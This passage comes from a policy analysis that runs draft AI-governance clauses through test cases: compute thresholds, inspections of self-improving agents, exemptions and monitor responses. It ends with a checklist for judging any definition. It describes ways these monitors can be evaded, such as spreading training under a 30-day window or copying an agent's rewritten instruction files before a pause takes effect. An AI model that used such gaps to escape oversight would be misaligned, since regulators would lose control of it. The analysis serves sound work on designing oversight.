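Adding up all the training behind a model catches the 200 small runs, but it also stops the recommender on its 51st day, when the total passes 10²³ FLOP. Counting only the last 30 days would spare the recommender, but a developer could then add 9 × 10²² FLOP to an old model every 30 days, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in a year. It seems better to keep the lifetime total and let the recommender's owner apply for an exemption, with viewing records as the approved data. The definition should also count models as combined only if their parameters are merged. Otherwise, a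 weather service that averaged the forecasts of 50 separate models might break the rule.

Extending the approved list to every automated search would stop AIDE², but it would also stop FairlySymbolic and anyone who lets an office assistant rewrite its own instructions. Enforcing this rule would require running the monitor on ordinary computers everywhere.

Clause 3 does best if inspectors test whole systems, including tools and instructions, in every monitored data centre every three months. The grid solver and the recommender would fail the hacking and research tests, so they would stay legal. A merged model or a self-improving agent would become illegal if it passed either test, but by then the dangerous system would already exist. AIDE² proposed a rewrite about every two hours, so more than a thousand rewrites could come between tests. If the final AIDE² agent passed the research test,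 the human-made agent it was compared with might pass too, in which case the clause would ban a product already in use.

Test scores can also exaggerate an improvement. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents had to predict which papers a conference would accept. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, while later agents reached 0.71. An inspector comparing only the scores would have overestimated the gain in ability, because part of the increase came from correcting the format.

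If clause 4 exempted all driving research instead of a named project, the general planner could remain exempt as a driving model. Removing all exemptions would prevent that, but it would also have blocked the original driving model.

The table omits clause 5 because changing it doesn't affect which projects the monitor flags. It does affect how much damage a mistake does. If the monitor deleted models instead of pausing jobs, the false alarm on day 51 would destroy the recommender, whereas a pause makes its suggestions slightly stale for three days. A pause is less effective against self-improving agents, because their new instructions are ordinary files that somebody may already have copied.

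After two of Clause 6's yearly cuts, the approval threshold falls to 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the recommender's owner needs a new approval every day. The 200 small runs need approval too, though the group could respond by making them smaller. If the limits never fell, the recommender would stay legal, but better methods would make every permitted run more capable.

### A checklist for any definition

A reader can put a treaty or bill through the same six cases, then ask:

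- What observation makes the monitor act, and can an instrument record it before the dangerous system exists?
- Does the limit apply to each run or to all the training behind a model? Try it on 200 merged models and on a recommender with daily updates.
- Does the rule cover a model alone, or the model with its tools and instructions?
- What happens to work that changes no parameters, uses no gradients or needs no AI chips?
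- Which products would be illegal on the first day, and did the drafters intend that?
- How long does an exemption take to get, and exactly what change ends it?
- How many false alarms would there be in a year, given the number of jobs the monitor will check?
- Can people undo the monitor's first response, and does anyone's safety depend on the system it stops?
- What will the limits be in two years if the people in charge do nothing?
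- Who can change the wording, the numbers or the software, and who would find out?
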